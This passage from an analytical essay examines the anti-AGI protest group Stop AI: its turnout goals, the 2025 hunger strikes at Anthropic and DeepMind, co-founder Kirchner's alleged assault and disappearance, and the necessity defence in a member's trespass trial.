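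In the United States, 3.5% of the population is about 12 million people. Organisers of the "No Kings" protests against President Trump in October 2025 claimed about seven million participants, or 2%, on one of the largest days of protest in American history. Stop AI's gatherings drew closer to 20 people. Gazetteer SF reported that even the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial in 2026 drew about 20 members and no other news outlet.

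Turnout was 35 people in February 2025, and it would have to double more than 18 times to reach the group's target of 12 million. If it doubled every year, that would happen in the 2040s. It would have to double every two months to get there within three years, Kaufmyn's upper limit, or every 20 days to get there within one. A movement can grow that fast for a while after a shock, but Stop AI's only plan for causing one was more arrests.

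Stop AI thought the target was realistic because polls already showed that most Americans wanted regulators to prevent superintelligence. Ellen was more doubtful and pointed out that answering a poll takes little commitment. Even if the 63% who gave that answer in one poll firmly held the view, about one in eighteen of them would have to join a protest to meet the target.

Reaching 3.5% once wouldn't secure a permanent ban either. Chenoweth's figure refers to participation at a campaign's peak. A dictator who has fled the country has usually gone for good, but a ban needs support for as long as it lasts, including in decades when nobody is marching and a rival country seems to be getting ahead. The ban would also have to cover rival countries. Stop AI planned to reach its target in the United States first and then help people in China and Russia resist their governments if necessary, and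 its proposal says the group should be prepared to die in that resistance. In China, 3.5% of the population is about 49 million people, and organising such a protest there would mean prison.

### Did Just Stop Oil win?

The proposal also cites Just Stop Oil, a British climate group known for roadblocks, which it says "successfully pressured the UK parliament" into issuing no new oil and gas licences with far less than 1% of the population taking part. Stop AI concluded that blocking roads and company entrances "does work in 2024".

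Just Stop Oil got much of what it asked for, but the claim is wrong about who agreed to it and probably overstates the effect of the blockades. The group began blocking oil terminals in April 2022. The Conservative government opened a new licensing round that October and later awarded dozens of licences. It also made "locking on", which includes attaching oneself to a building, a specific crime. The opposition Labour Party promised to issue no licences for new fields, and this became government policy when Labour won the July 2024 election. Parliament had still not banned such licences when Stop AI last edited its proposal in February 2025.

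The blockades may have helped by keeping oil in the news. But Labour had other reasons for the policy, including a 2021 International Energy Agency report that found a path to net zero emissions needed no new oil and gas fields. Labour's leader, Keir Starmer, repeatedly condemned Just Stop Oil's tactics. We can safely conclude only that the blockades didn't prevent the policy. This is encouraging for Stop AI, but it is much weaker than evidence that the blockades caused the policy.

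Just Stop Oil also had advantages that Stop AI lacked. By its own count, its supporters were arrested more than 3,000 times. Blocking a fuel terminal stops deliveries, and some petrol stations ran short in 2022. The group's demand was also narrow enough that a party could promise no new licences and still let existing fields produce oil for decades. The comparable demand for AI would be a halt to new, larger models, which is roughly what PauseAI asks for.

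### Thirty days outside Anthropic

On 1 September 2025, Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. He sent a letter through a security guard to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asking for a meeting. He planned to continue the strike until Amodei agreed.

The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) lists Reichstadter's three demands: that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI, that it use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, and that Amodei explain why he believed he had the right to risk other people's lives. In the statement reproduced in *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, Reichstadter wrote, "We are in an emergency," and also asked the company to repair the harm it had already done.

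Neither the demands nor the statement includes a call for a permanent ban, though Reichstadter still believed in one. On day 16 he told an interviewer that Stop AI's core principle was that superintelligence is too dangerous "ever to be built", and contrasted this with PauseAI's position. He evidently saw no need to call for a permanent ban in a letter to Anthropic, which could stop its own work but had no power to ban anyone else's.

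One reader of the statement thought the reason to go to Anthropic was its reputation for taking safety more seriously than its rivals. Many employees already worried about AI, so a hunger strike outside might start an argument among them, and Amodei would look inconsistent if he ignored it after warning so often about the risks. Amodei had also signed the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Reichstadter seems to have hoped for something similar. He told a fellow striker the story of Abraham, who bargained with God to spare Sodom if it held ten righteous people, and added, "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic."

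There is no sign that anyone resigned from Anthropic over the hunger strike. If ten engineers had, that would have been noncooperation in Sharp's sense, and it might have harmed the company more than chaining a door would. Amodei never responded, and Reichstadter stopped after 30 days because, he later told Gazetteer SF, his "body was beginning to shut down".

### A conditional demand in London

On 5 September, four days after Reichstadter began, Michaël Trazzi started a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Trazzi, a 29-year-old former AI safety researcher, runs The Inside View, where Elmore had given an interview the year before. Denys Sheremet, who had dropped out of a master's degree in AI, came from Amsterdam and joined him on the third day.

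Trazzi had read Reichstadter's statement closely. His own, reproduced in *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, opens in nearly the same way and describes the same emergency, but makes a quite different demand. Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that the company would halt work on frontier models if all the other major AI companies did the same. He told Waite (2025), in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*, that he had looked for something Hassabis "might actually do, or agree to, in the next couple of weeks". Trazzi saw the promise, which would not have required DeepMind to stop anything immediately, as a first step towards a halt under an international agreement.

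Critics disagreed about whether the demand was clever or pointless. One argued that the promise would have no practical effect, because the other companies would never all agree unless governments made them, and that Trazzi should instead have asked DeepMind to lobby for a government halt. Another saw that as the demand's strength, because Hassabis could accept it while giving up almost nothing, and campaigners would gain a major publicity victory.

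Hassabis made no such promise during the strike, although a colleague apparently passed him Trazzi's letter. Trazzi fainted and ended his strike after about a week, on the advice of two doctors, while Sheremet continued. In January 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer at Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused, and he answered, "I think so." That is close to what Trazzi had wanted, though there is no evidence that the strike influenced Hassabis's answer. In *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, Trazzi cites press coverage and support from DeepMind employees as signs of success.

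Neither demand therefore got a response at the time. Reichstadter had also made his strike easy to end, since Amodei only had to meet with him. The strikes differed in length and targeted different people, so comparing them can't show much about which demand works better. But the comparison does show that a person can go on hunger strike outside an AI company without believing that AGI must never be built.

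### Why break the law?

A hunger strike on a public pavement is legal, so the London strike isn't evidence that people making a conditional demand would also chain doors. PauseAI campaigned with much the same urgency but kept to the law, and Kirchner already wanted a permanent ban when he was at the lawful rally of February 2024. Neither wanting a permanent ban nor fearing imminent disaster seems to be enough by itself to lead people to blockade.

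Stop AI's members usually justified their lawbreaking by saying there was little time left. Before he locked the doors in February 2025, Reichstadter claimed a right to act against "an imminent threat to our lives". Kaufmyn described the danger she saw in the next one to three years, then asked reporters what they would do if they believed the same. The proposal argues that if AGI turns out to be more than five years away, the group will have worried too early, and "that is fine", but if it is a year or two away and nobody acts, everyone dies. It concludes that members should do everything short of violence now.

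The argument is sound but incomplete, because acting too early also has drawbacks. The proposal says that criminal records don't matter "if we're all dead", but they matter a good deal if humanity survives. A judge can also order convicted or accused protesters to stay away from the company, and a group of 20 can't easily replace its organisers. Above all, urgency alone isn't a reason to choose blockades over phoning a senator. Members also had to believe that lawful methods were too slow or had already failed.

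(Their statements after the arrests need some caution. A necessity defence generally requires an imminent danger and no adequate legal alternative, so the defendants had a legal reason to stress both.)

Lawful methods were still being tried when the blockades began in September 2024. PauseAI US was only about a year old, and California's legislature had just passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut the models down. The bill was still unsigned during the first two blockades. The governor vetoed it on 29 September, three weeks before the sit-in at Florida Street. A protester could fairly have cited the veto as evidence that companies had too much influence, but the first two blockades came before it.

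The demand that AGI never be built may have mattered most here. Someone willing to accept AGI once it was safe could have seen SB 1047 as progress, and its veto as a reason to try again with a better bill. For Stop AI, even a signed bill would have been a kind of defeat, because it would have let companies keep building AGI as long as they followed the rules. No legislature was considering anything close to a permanent ban, so a campaigner who would accept nothing less had reason to think that lawful politics had failed almost from the start.

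## The break over nonviolence (November 2025)

Stop AI's members often broke the law, but they promised not to use violence. "We will never turn violent," the group wrote in its proposal, and it promised to condemn anyone who did. Ellen wrote in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* that the group refused to work with any activist who had "other plans". In November 2025, members had to apply this pledge to Sam Kirchner, one of their founders, whom they accused of assaulting the group's new leader. Five days later, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that police attributed to him. Kirchner disappeared that week. He has not given his side in public, so most of this account comes from people who had just fallen out with him.

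The proposal's reasons for nonviolence are practical. Stop AI argues that violence "will not work" and cites Chenoweth's finding that nonviolent campaigns succeed about twice as often as violent ones. It doesn't say in the proposal that hurting an AI developer would be wrong even if it worked. A member who lost faith in sit-ins would lose one of the written reasons for the pledge but still have the other, because the failure of sit-ins wouldn't make violence any more effective.

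### The week of 16 November

Matthew Hall joined Stop AI in 2025, and the members elected him leader on 28 October. Levy (2025), in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, called him the "interim leader" less than a month later, so the members may have meant the post to be temporary. Hall wanted to frighten people less, but Kirchner preferred the group's older, gloomier message.

The quarrel began at a planning meeting on Sunday 16 November. Hall and Kaufmyn told a reporter that Kirchner argued with the others about the wording of material for an upcoming demonstration, then walked out, saying he would carry out his idea alone. Hall said Kirchner confronted him that evening and demanded access to the group's money. Hall refused, and Kirchner allegedly punched him several times in the head.

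Kaufmyn did not see the alleged assault, but she went with Hall to the hospital, where staff examined him for a concussion. Hall showed the reporter his discharge form, which supports his claim that he needed treatment but is not evidence of who hit him. Stop AI wrote that members met Kirchner later that day, and that he accepted responsibility and agreed to publicly acknowledge what he had done.

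On Monday morning, Hall said, Kirchner was apologetic but torn. He was exasperated by the movement's slow progress and thought nonviolence wasn't working. Hall remembers his exact words as "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." Members called the San Francisco police that day to say they were worried about what Kirchner might do, but according to Hall and Kaufmyn, nothing came of the call. For the next few days the members dealt with the matter privately, and were still in contact with Kirchner on Thursday evening.

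Shortly before 4 a.m. on Friday 21 November, Kirchner posted on X that he was "no longer part of Stop AI". He was due at the San Francisco courthouse a few hours later for a hearing in the case over the OpenAI blockades. The group had invited reporters to meet him and the other defendants on the steps at eight. Kirchner never arrived, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Members found his home in West Oakland unlocked, with nobody inside. His laptop and phone were still there, but Morgan reports that his bicycle and camping gear were gone. The members called the police again and warned security staff at the major American AI companies.

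Just before 11 a.m., someone called 911 about a man who was allegedly threatening to harm people near OpenAI's offices. According to WIRED, police radio traffic named the suspect and included a claim that he might have bought weapons to use at other OpenAI sites. OpenAI sent its employees three pictures of the man and told them to stay inside. It asked anyone leaving to take off their badge and avoid clothes with the company's logo. A senior member of the security team told them there was no sign of "active threat activity". The next day, Stop AI named Kirchner in a public statement and said it had expelled him.

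### Where the accounts differ

It is unclear whether the disputed wording was for a banner or for some other material. Morgan describes the cause more broadly, as Kirchner's frustration that the group was moving away from its radical message.

The accounts differ more seriously about the money. City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that Kirchner had assaulted a member who would not let him buy a weapon with the group's funds. It attributed this to Stop AI, but the group made a weaker claim. It wrote that the member had refused Kirchner access to funds, and that Kirchner's behaviour made the member afraid he might get a weapon. Hall said only that, given Kirchner's demeanour, he was concerned about what the money might be for. Kirchner had just announced that he would go ahead with his own idea for the demonstration, so he may have wanted the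 money for that.

The reported threats are hard to verify. Goldman writes, citing unnamed callers to police, that Kirchner threatened to go to several OpenAI offices to "murder people". Stop AI, whose members had seen much more of him that week, wrote that it was "unaware of any specific threat". City Journal left open whether the man in the 911 call was Kirchner.

The callers may have heard something that his friends had not, or the group's own warning may have become more alarming as it passed from person to person. Hall had feared that Kirchner might get a weapon, and by Friday morning the police were discussing whether he had already bought weapons. Morgan's account fits the second explanation, since it traces the lockdown to a call from a Stop AI member who thought Kirchner could be dangerous. None of these reports quotes a threat in Kirchner's own words.

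Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a Wall Street Journal report from July 2026, gives a second version of his remark about nonviolence. In this version, Kirchner told a friend at their last meeting that he was done and that it was too late for nonviolence. He may have said this on another occasion, or it may be Hall's story, altered by translation into Swedish. Neither version mentions a plan. Someone who gives up on nonviolence might have sabotage in mind rather than attacks on people, since PauseAI, for example, counts property damage as violence.

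### The search for Kirchner

Hall spent two and a half weeks looking for Kirchner in the hills and alleys of the Bay Area. According to SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*, he worried that Kirchner might turn to violence or come to harm. Kaufmyn suspected Kirchner was camping somewhere. In early December, the police were still searching for Kirchner and warned that he could be armed.

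Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, when Goldman wrote about the group. In June, a reporter from Gazetteer SF asked about him at a press conference, and Kaufmyn turned to the livestream camera and asked him to get in touch. "We're worried about you and we really care about you," she said. Omni's summary the following month still listed his whereabouts as unknown. None of these reports mentions any charge over the alleged assault or the alleged threats. The warrant of 21 November was for missing court in the blockade case.

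### How the group responded

Stop AI kept its promise to condemn violence. It disavowed Kirchner's actions "in the strongest possible terms" and told the police about him, a serious step for a small group to take against a founder. City Journal, otherwise very critical of Stop AI, credited it for this.

The group waited until Friday to warn the companies, although Hall had heard the remark about nonviolence on Monday. That delay is fair to criticize, though it probably looked more reasonable at the time than it does now. Members said they hadn't thought Kirchner was an immediate threat, or that he had a weapon or the means to get one. They had also called the police on Monday, and telling every AI company that he was dangerous would have been a serious step to take over one fight and one sentence.

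The statement ended with a message telling Kirchner that the group cared about him and that, as far as it knew, he hadn't crossed a line he couldn't come back from. It closed with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One reader found this slogan badly out of place on a day when hundreds of people feared that the group's co-founder might attack them. The same reader objected to the suggestion that Kirchner could come back, and thought his work on AI had to end. Another reader took the group to mean only that he had not yet seriously hurt anyone.

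The break was also costly for the group's legal campaign. Members told SFGATE that the subpoena for Altman became void because Kirchner missed the hearing at which the court was to discuss it. Hall called this "a heavy blow", since the group had seen the subpoena as progress. (The court postponed the case itself to December.)

Kaufmyn told Morgan in early 2026 that she sat on a leadership council, and by April the group had five co-leaders. It isn't clear whether the November quarrel prompted the move to shared leadership. With several leaders, the group no longer depends on one person to refuse a demand for money.

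Stop AI's tone has changed as well. Its last public event of 2025 was a "Vigil for Humanity" at San Francisco City Hall, where members held lanterns and prayed for the protection of everyone, including AI company employees. "We think their lives are sacred and important too," one member said. This is a moral reason for nonviolence, which the proposal lacked, and it would hold even if violence were shown to work. Some members of Extinction Rebellion have been mentoring the group in "regenerative culture", which means building healthy relationships among activists through mutual care.

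Hall wanted to tell people that a better future was still possible, "rather than just trying to scare people, even if the truth is scary". He also talked about helping to organise a global general strike before AI took so many jobs that withholding labour would no longer have any effect. A strike would be noncooperation, the class of Sharp's methods that Stop AI had largely skipped, and it would suit people who fear for their jobs but have no opinion about superintelligence. But Stop AI, which has trouble drawing enough people to fill the steps of City Hall, would need millions of workers to take part.

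None of this softened the demand for a permanent ban, which Hall repeated to Levy on the day of the lockdown.

### Is Reichstadter still a member?

The other founder's position is unclear. Morgan reports that Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes. Goldman quotes an April 2026 post on X in which Stop AI wrote that it had removed both founders in 2025. Two months after that post, Gazetteer SF described Reichstadter as "currently affiliated" with the group after he spoke at its press conference.

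These accounts may be compatible. Reichstadter was still a defendant in the blockade case, so he had a reason to appear beside Kaufmyn long after he stopped being a member. He stood with her outside the courthouse on 21 November, and the group's press invitation that day called him one of the "Stop AI defendants". A reporter who saw him at the microphone in June could easily have assumed he was a member. Alternatively, he may have rejoined by then.

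The group's own version needs some caution because Stop AI posted it only days after the attack on Altman's home, when it had good reason to distance itself from its more radical founders. Its statement that it removed both men also makes their cases sound alike. Kirchner was expelled after an alleged assault, but these accounts contain no accusation that Reichstadter hurt anyone.

In September 2024, however, Reichstadter wrote that if society took precautions against AGI developers in proportion to the danger, many "would have a bullet put through their head". Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* reproduces the post. He remained one of Stop AI's main organisers for most of the next year. The group's original pledge covered people who "do something violent", and he had only written something. In its April 2026 post, Stop AI said its current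 leaders are committed to nonviolence "in both actions and statements", which would cover a remark like this one.

### Did the rhetoric do it?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the communication researcher who wrote the Techdirt article, blames "imminent doom" rhetoric, which she argues can radicalise vulnerable people even if nobody tells them to be violent. City Journal lists similar warning signs: a disaffected young person, consumed by abstract risks and sure of his own righteousness, in a community that keeps raising the moral stakes.

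Stop AI's slogans included "Close OpenAI or We're All Gonna Die!", and at one protest somebody dressed as an OpenAI robot pretended to shoot a handcuffed man in the head. On a podcast in October 2024, Kirchner said he wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people. The host, John Sherman, took the episode down after Kirchner vanished, and publicly begged him not to use violence. Weiss-Blatt deserves credit for asking in December 2024, almost a year before the lockdown, whether the movement was "creating the next Unabomber".

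But Kirchner helped write this rhetoric, and he may have chosen such words because he already felt that way. The timing also fits her explanation poorly, because the group was toning down its message when he broke with it. If frightening slogans were the main cause, the crisis should have come when Stop AI was using them most. Her defenders could answer that a man who had spent more than a year telling crowds they were about to die would still believe it after the slogans changed, and would not calm down.

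Stop AI used to make two claims together, and it would help to separate them. The first, that AGI could kill everyone, is a prediction that politicians and AI researchers also make, and people need to hear it if it's true. The second is an accusation that OpenAI's staff are committing attempted murder. This is much more dangerous, because most people think it is right to use force to stop a murderer. Stop AI could warn about extinction as loudly as it likes without making this accusation. Weiss-Blatt wants less of both, but she thinks the extinction claims are misleading too. Readers who disagree with her about that can still accept her point about the accusation.

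Émile Torres, a philosopher who left the longtermist movement and became one of its best-known critics, has long warned that people who believe humanity's whole future is at stake may come to think that almost any means are justified. The defence of the 10¹² compute cap relies on the same reasoning, that even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction is worth an enormous sacrifice.

However, an attack on an AI company might also raise the risk by turning the public against the whole movement and making a ban less likely. In that case, higher stakes would make the attack a worse idea. High stakes can't justify violence unless people also believe that violence would work, and Stop AI denies this in its proposal. Kirchner reportedly said that nonviolence wasn't working, but nobody has reported him arguing that violence would work.

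### The deadline, the strain and the lost argument

Ellen blamed short deadlines in particular. In a post on X after the disappearance, Ellen said that an early activist had had "a mental health crisis" and asked people to stop saying that AGI may kill everyone by 2027. A deadline explains Kirchner's reported impatience better than high stakes do, because a slow campaign may still win if the world is safe for another fifty years. Stop AI's website spoke of preventing extinction "in 1-3 years", and by November 2025 the group had been campaigning for more than a year. Kirchner had also said on the podcast that criminal records don't matter if everyone will be dead soon, a belief that gives a person less reason to fear any punishment.

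Kaufmyn believed in much the same deadline, though, and she responded by preparing for a trial and looking after an injured colleague. Many members shared that belief, so it can't by itself explain why only one of them allegedly hit someone.

Kirchner's friends point to personal strain. Kaufmyn thought he was "really depressed" but found him too guarded to help. He often said that AI might kill his sister, and the fear seemed to be consuming him. An older activist, who had once become deeply depressed while protesting against nuclear weapons, sometimes urged him to slow down. After moving to California from Seattle, he had also stayed in a homeless shelter for four months and worked as a delivery driver, and he was about to go on trial. These are friends' impressions, not a diagnosis, and most depressed people never hurt anyone. The strain and the deadline could both be part of the explanation,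 because a person who expects his sister to die within three years has good reason to be distressed.

The alleged assault itself best fits a much more ordinary explanation, that Kirchner was losing control of a group he had started. Techdirt cites a report that Stop AI had only four full-time members and about 15 volunteers, so any change in leadership was personal. Within three months, his co-founder had left and the members had elected a newcomer who disliked his message. At the November meeting he lost an argument about the wording, and that evening he failed to get the money. Hall thought the disagreement over the message had made Kirchner feel "betrayed and scared". Kirchner's loss of control would explain why the trouble came in November and why the person who got hurt was Hall, who also wanted to ban superintelligence, rather than someone at OpenAI.

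Founders of bands and restaurants have fallen out in much the same way. Kirchner's beliefs about AI companies must matter too, because a lost argument doesn't explain why his friends feared for the safety of people at those companies. Hall was involved in the quarrel, and Kirchner might describe his own motives quite differently.

Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that people too easily lump together the groups that raise concerns about AI. He distinguishes those that want to destroy technology by force from those that want regulation or a pause. Omni's summary, for example, puts Kirchner in the same short article as an unknown gunman who fired 13 shots at a politician's house in Indianapolis and left a note opposing data centres. The note was not about extinction, and nobody accuses Kirchner of firing a shot.

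Stop AI doesn't fit neatly into Lubrano's distinction because it wants to eliminate a technology for good, but by law and without violence. The distinction is still useful if it refers to a group's methods, since a permanent ban is still a legal measure. Lubrano also warned that ignoring such groups can feed resentment, as he thinks it did with the Luddites, the English textile workers who turned to breaking machines in the 19th century. This might describe part of Kirchner's frustration, although he was getting more attention than ever that November, with Altman under subpoena and a trial approaching.

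### One case and the word "never"

The demand for a permanent ban can't on its own explain the sudden change in Kirchner's behavior. He had wanted AGI never to be built since at least February 2024, and there is no report of him hurting anyone in the 21 months that followed. Hall and Kaufmyn made the same demand throughout, and they were on the side that called the police.

The demand for a permanent ban could still have contributed indirectly to the break, because a campaigner who will accept nothing less may see little value in partial victories. Hall saw the subpoena as progress, but within two weeks of it Kirchner reportedly complained that the movement was too slow. This link is conjecture, and Kirchner's belief that little time was left would explain his complaint just as well.

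Comparing groups doesn't settle the matter either. One person in a group of about 20 is 5%, but with such a small group, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about one in 800 to one in four. If one activist in 800 eventually assaulted a colleague, whatever their cause, there would be one such case on average among 40 groups of Stop AI's size, and reporters would write about the group where it happened. Stop AI is also far smaller than PauseAI and breaks the law, and either difference could matter more than its demand for a permanent ban. PauseAI's conditional demand doesn't keep violent people away, since the man accused of attacking Altman's home in April 2026 had posted on PauseAI's public server as well as on Stop AI's forum.

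## The trespass cases and the jailing of Wynd Kaufmyn (2025–2026)

Stop AI's members admitted blocking OpenAI's doors but looked forward to a trial, where they hoped a jury would excuse them after hearing how dangerous AGI could be. The group told KQED that it would be the first time in history that "a jury of normal people" considered the threat of extinction. No member faced a jury in San Francisco until June 2026, when Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, stood trial for sitting in front of a chain that someone else had locked.

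### Seventeen months of postponements

Kirchner and Reichstadter were first due to stand trial on 6 January 2025, over the three blockades of 2024. Stop AI told supporters to expect a delay until late that month. It is unclear what the court did next, but the trial can't have gone ahead, because Gazetteer SF describes Kaufmyn as the first member to stand trial in the city. She had joined the founders as a defendant by November, after the sit-in of February 2025.

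At the 21 November hearing, which Kirchner missed, the court moved the trial to 5 December, Levy reports. Two days before the new date, Reichstadter announced on X that he would keep protesting at OpenAI, although a judge had barred him from the premises. Police arrested him there the next day. He was still in jail without bond on 5 December, when his trial should have begun, and the court postponed it again, to 29 January 2026. KQED doesn't give a reason for the delay.

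Another four months passed before Kaufmyn's trial. She told Gazetteer SF that the court's order to appear had come only the previous Thursday, which left the group little time to attract reporters. She stood trial alone. Kirchner was missing, but Reichstadter spoke at her press conference that morning, and it is unclear why the court didn't try the two of them together.

Of the three defendants, Kaufmyn played the smallest part in the February blockade. Reichstadter locked the chain. The San Francisco District Attorney announced the verdict under a headline about a woman "chaining doors", but in the summary of the evidence attributed the chain to "the protesters" and said only that Kaufmyn sat in front of it and refused to move.

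### The subpoena for Sam Altman

On 3 November 2025, a member of the defence team served Altman with a subpoena, an order to testify, while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. Reichstadter wanted Altman to tell the jury that he was "consciously endangering the existence of humanity". Altman's lawyers asked the court to cancel the subpoena. On 21 November, Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to whichever judge would preside over the trial, according to KQED.

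The members' claim that Kirchner's absence made the subpoena void is hard to reconcile with Evangelista's ruling, unless the subpoena belonged to Kirchner's part of the case. A judge cancelled the subpoena in December. When her trial opened, Kaufmyn still hoped to have it reissued and thought Altman's testimony would be "more than appropriate" if the judge allowed a necessity defence. There is no report that Altman ever testified.

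Without Altman as a witness, the defence probably lost more publicity than evidence. Kaufmyn could still explain her fears by citing his public remark that the worst case for AI is "lights out for all of us". But he could have told the jury how dangerous OpenAI thought its work was in February 2025, and how soon it expected the danger.

### What the necessity defence requires

California's courts developed the necessity defence themselves, without a statute. In *The People v. Wayne Hansen Hsiung* (2026), the California Court of Appeal described it as a "very limited" defence that reflects a policy decision not to punish someone even though prosecutors have proved the crime. Under the state's official jury instruction, CALCRIM 3403, a defendant has to prove that:

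1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
4. She actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person would have believed this too in the same circumstances.
6. She did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

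Prosecutors must prove the crime beyond a reasonable doubt, but the defendant must prove necessity. She has to show only that each of the six elements is more likely true than not. If she fails on any one, the defence fails.

She also has to show the judge substantial evidence for all six elements of the necessity defence, meaning that a reasonable jury that believed all the evidence could find the act justified. Otherwise the judge won't give the instruction that allows the jury to consider the defence.

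Appeal judges have held that people facing immediate harm were entitled to the defence. In a 1974 case, a prisoner had escaped because other inmates were about to sexually attack her. In a 1998 case, a homeless man had slept in a public park because he had nowhere else to go. In both cases, the illegal act itself prevented the harm.

### Would a chained door qualify?

The first element was a serious problem for Kaufmyn. In the Hsiung case, the California Court of Appeal took an emergency to mean an unforeseen situation that calls for immediate action, and treated long preparation as evidence against one. Kaufmyn had forecast that extinction might come within one to three years, which gives a government very little time to act but is a long way off for an emergency. Stop AI had also announced the sit-in beforehand.

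Stop AI's best answer is that the emergency is the last chance to prevent the disaster, and that chance may come long before the disaster itself. Reichstadter made a similar argument in December, writing that "we do not know which day will be the last" to stop the race to superintelligence. This uncertainty is a good reason to campaign early, but it also makes it hard to prove that the group had to act on 22 February 2025 in particular.

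On the second element, the prosecution could point out that the police offered to let the protest continue on the pavement. Kaufmyn could fairly reply that standing there wouldn't stop OpenAI from building AGI, although the chain wouldn't have stopped it either.

Lobbying, lawsuits and elections were also legal alternatives. In 1985, the Court of Appeal refused the defence to people who had trespassed at a nuclear missile plant, because they had not shown that they lacked an adequate alternative. That ruling may be the closest precedent for Stop AI's case, since those protesters were also trying to prevent a catastrophe that might come at any time or never.

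Kaufmyn had to show that no legal method could adequately address the danger. Campaigners had little hope of getting a permanent ban soon by lawful means, even if they would accept nothing less, but a weaker law might have been adequate. After the verdict, she told Gazetteer SF that the group was turning to the legislators in City Hall because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". A prosecutor could have argued that the group had the same legal option in February 2025.

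The third element was easier for her. A chain on a front door could trap people in a fire, but the offices were closed, and none of the accounts mentions an injury. The activists in the Hsiung case had taken much greater risks. At a duck farm, some locked themselves by the neck to a processing line. The line unexpectedly started moving, and workers had to stop it.

However, the fourth and fifth elements were harder to prove because the offices were closed. Kaufmyn's fear of extinction seems sincere, but the defense also required her to believe that blocking the doors was necessary to prevent extinction. The defendants wanted to raise awareness in court, which suggests that they saw the blockade at least partly as a message. But Kirchner had said through his bullhorn that they would "try to prevent them from building that AGI system".

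A reasonable person could share Kaufmyn's fear. Stop AI's members often cite the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 20%. But a juror who accepted this estimate would still have to ask how much blockading closed offices reduced the risk.

Kaufmyn should have been able to meet the sixth element easily, because she had taught at City College of San Francisco for about 40 years and had no part in building OpenAI's models.

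### The ruling on Wayne Hsiung

The Court of Appeal, whose published opinions bind California's trial courts, issued the Hsiung ruling on 30 April 2026, weeks before Kaufmyn's trial. Wayne Hsiung co-founded Direct Action Everywhere, an animal-rights network whose members enter farms without permission, film the animals and remove some that they think need urgent care. In 2023, a jury convicted him of two trespass offences and conspiracy over protests at two poultry farms in Sonoma County, north of San Francisco.

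Hsiung's trial judge refused to let the jury consider a necessity defence, ruling that it doesn't cover harm to animals and that a planned action isn't a response to an emergency. The appeal judges relied mainly on the lack of an emergency. They assumed for the sake of argument that cruelty to animals could sometimes justify a crime, but held that Hsiung's evidence was still insufficient.

| | Hsiung's case | Kaufmyn's case |
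|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | Animals suffering on farms | Human extinction |
| Timing of the harm | Already happening, according to the activists | Possible within one to three years, according to Kaufmyn |
| Direct effect of the action | Activists removed some birds | Protesters blocked the doors of a closed office |
| Preparation | Legal opinions, veterinary advice and training | A public announcement and volunteers for arrest |
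| Legal alternative | A sworn complaint to a magistrate | Protest on the pavement, or political campaigning |

Kaufmyn was trying to protect people, so she didn't face the objection about animals. She may also have had fewer legal alternatives. The appeal judges noted that Hsiung could have made a sworn complaint of cruelty, which can oblige a magistrate to order a search. Someone who fears AGI has no similar procedure, because building it is legal.

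But AI development is legal, which also counts against her. Since the defence rests on public policy, judges have refused it to people who broke the law to prevent something the state allows. One defendant had hoarded dozens of cats to save them from euthanasia, which California law permits. A judge could easily apply the same reasoning to AI development, which California regulates but does not prohibit.

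Hsiung won part of his appeal. One of his convictions was for trespass with intent to interfere with a business (Penal Code section 602(k)). The judges held that an honest but mistaken belief in a necessity defence could show that he lacked the criminal intent this offence requires. They reversed that conviction and the one for conspiracy, and sent both back to the trial court. His conviction for refusing to leave private property stood, because that offence doesn't require the same kind of intent.

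Section 602(k) was also one of Kaufmyn's four charges, so even if her judge ruled out necessity, she could have argued that she honestly believed the defense protected her. Reichstadter had claimed a "right of necessity" just before he locked the doors, so the group's lawyers didn't invent the idea later. Hsiung had stronger evidence, though, because he carried a law professor's written opinion. Simpson (2026), in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, warned that an opinion written to reach the desired result would probably undermine a claim of good faith. Kaufmyn had also said she was willing to go to jail, which suggests she knew a court might disagree with her.

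### Stuart Russell's testimony

The defence called Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, as an expert witness. It is unclear exactly what he said to the jury, but Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that his testimony made the guilty verdict surprising.

IBTimes UK reported in August 2026 that Russell was calling for rigorous safety guarantees. A month later, in an interview covered in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he argued that merely slowing down was the wrong approach and called for "a barrier across the track". Developers could cross it once they had shown that their system had the necessary safety properties, much as manufacturers must for aeroplanes and medicines.

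Russell's position is conditional. In the 2040 example, he might well approve the mathematicians' design, while Stop AI would still want it banned. He also believes developers could in principle show that a system is safe enough to release, which the group denies.

Russell was still a suitable witness for Kaufmyn. To prove necessity, she had to show an emergency in February 2025, but not that AGI would still be too dangerous in 2040. A PauseAI supporter who had sat in front of the same doors could have called him and made the same argument. Jurors may even have found Russell more credible because he doesn't share the group's full demand.

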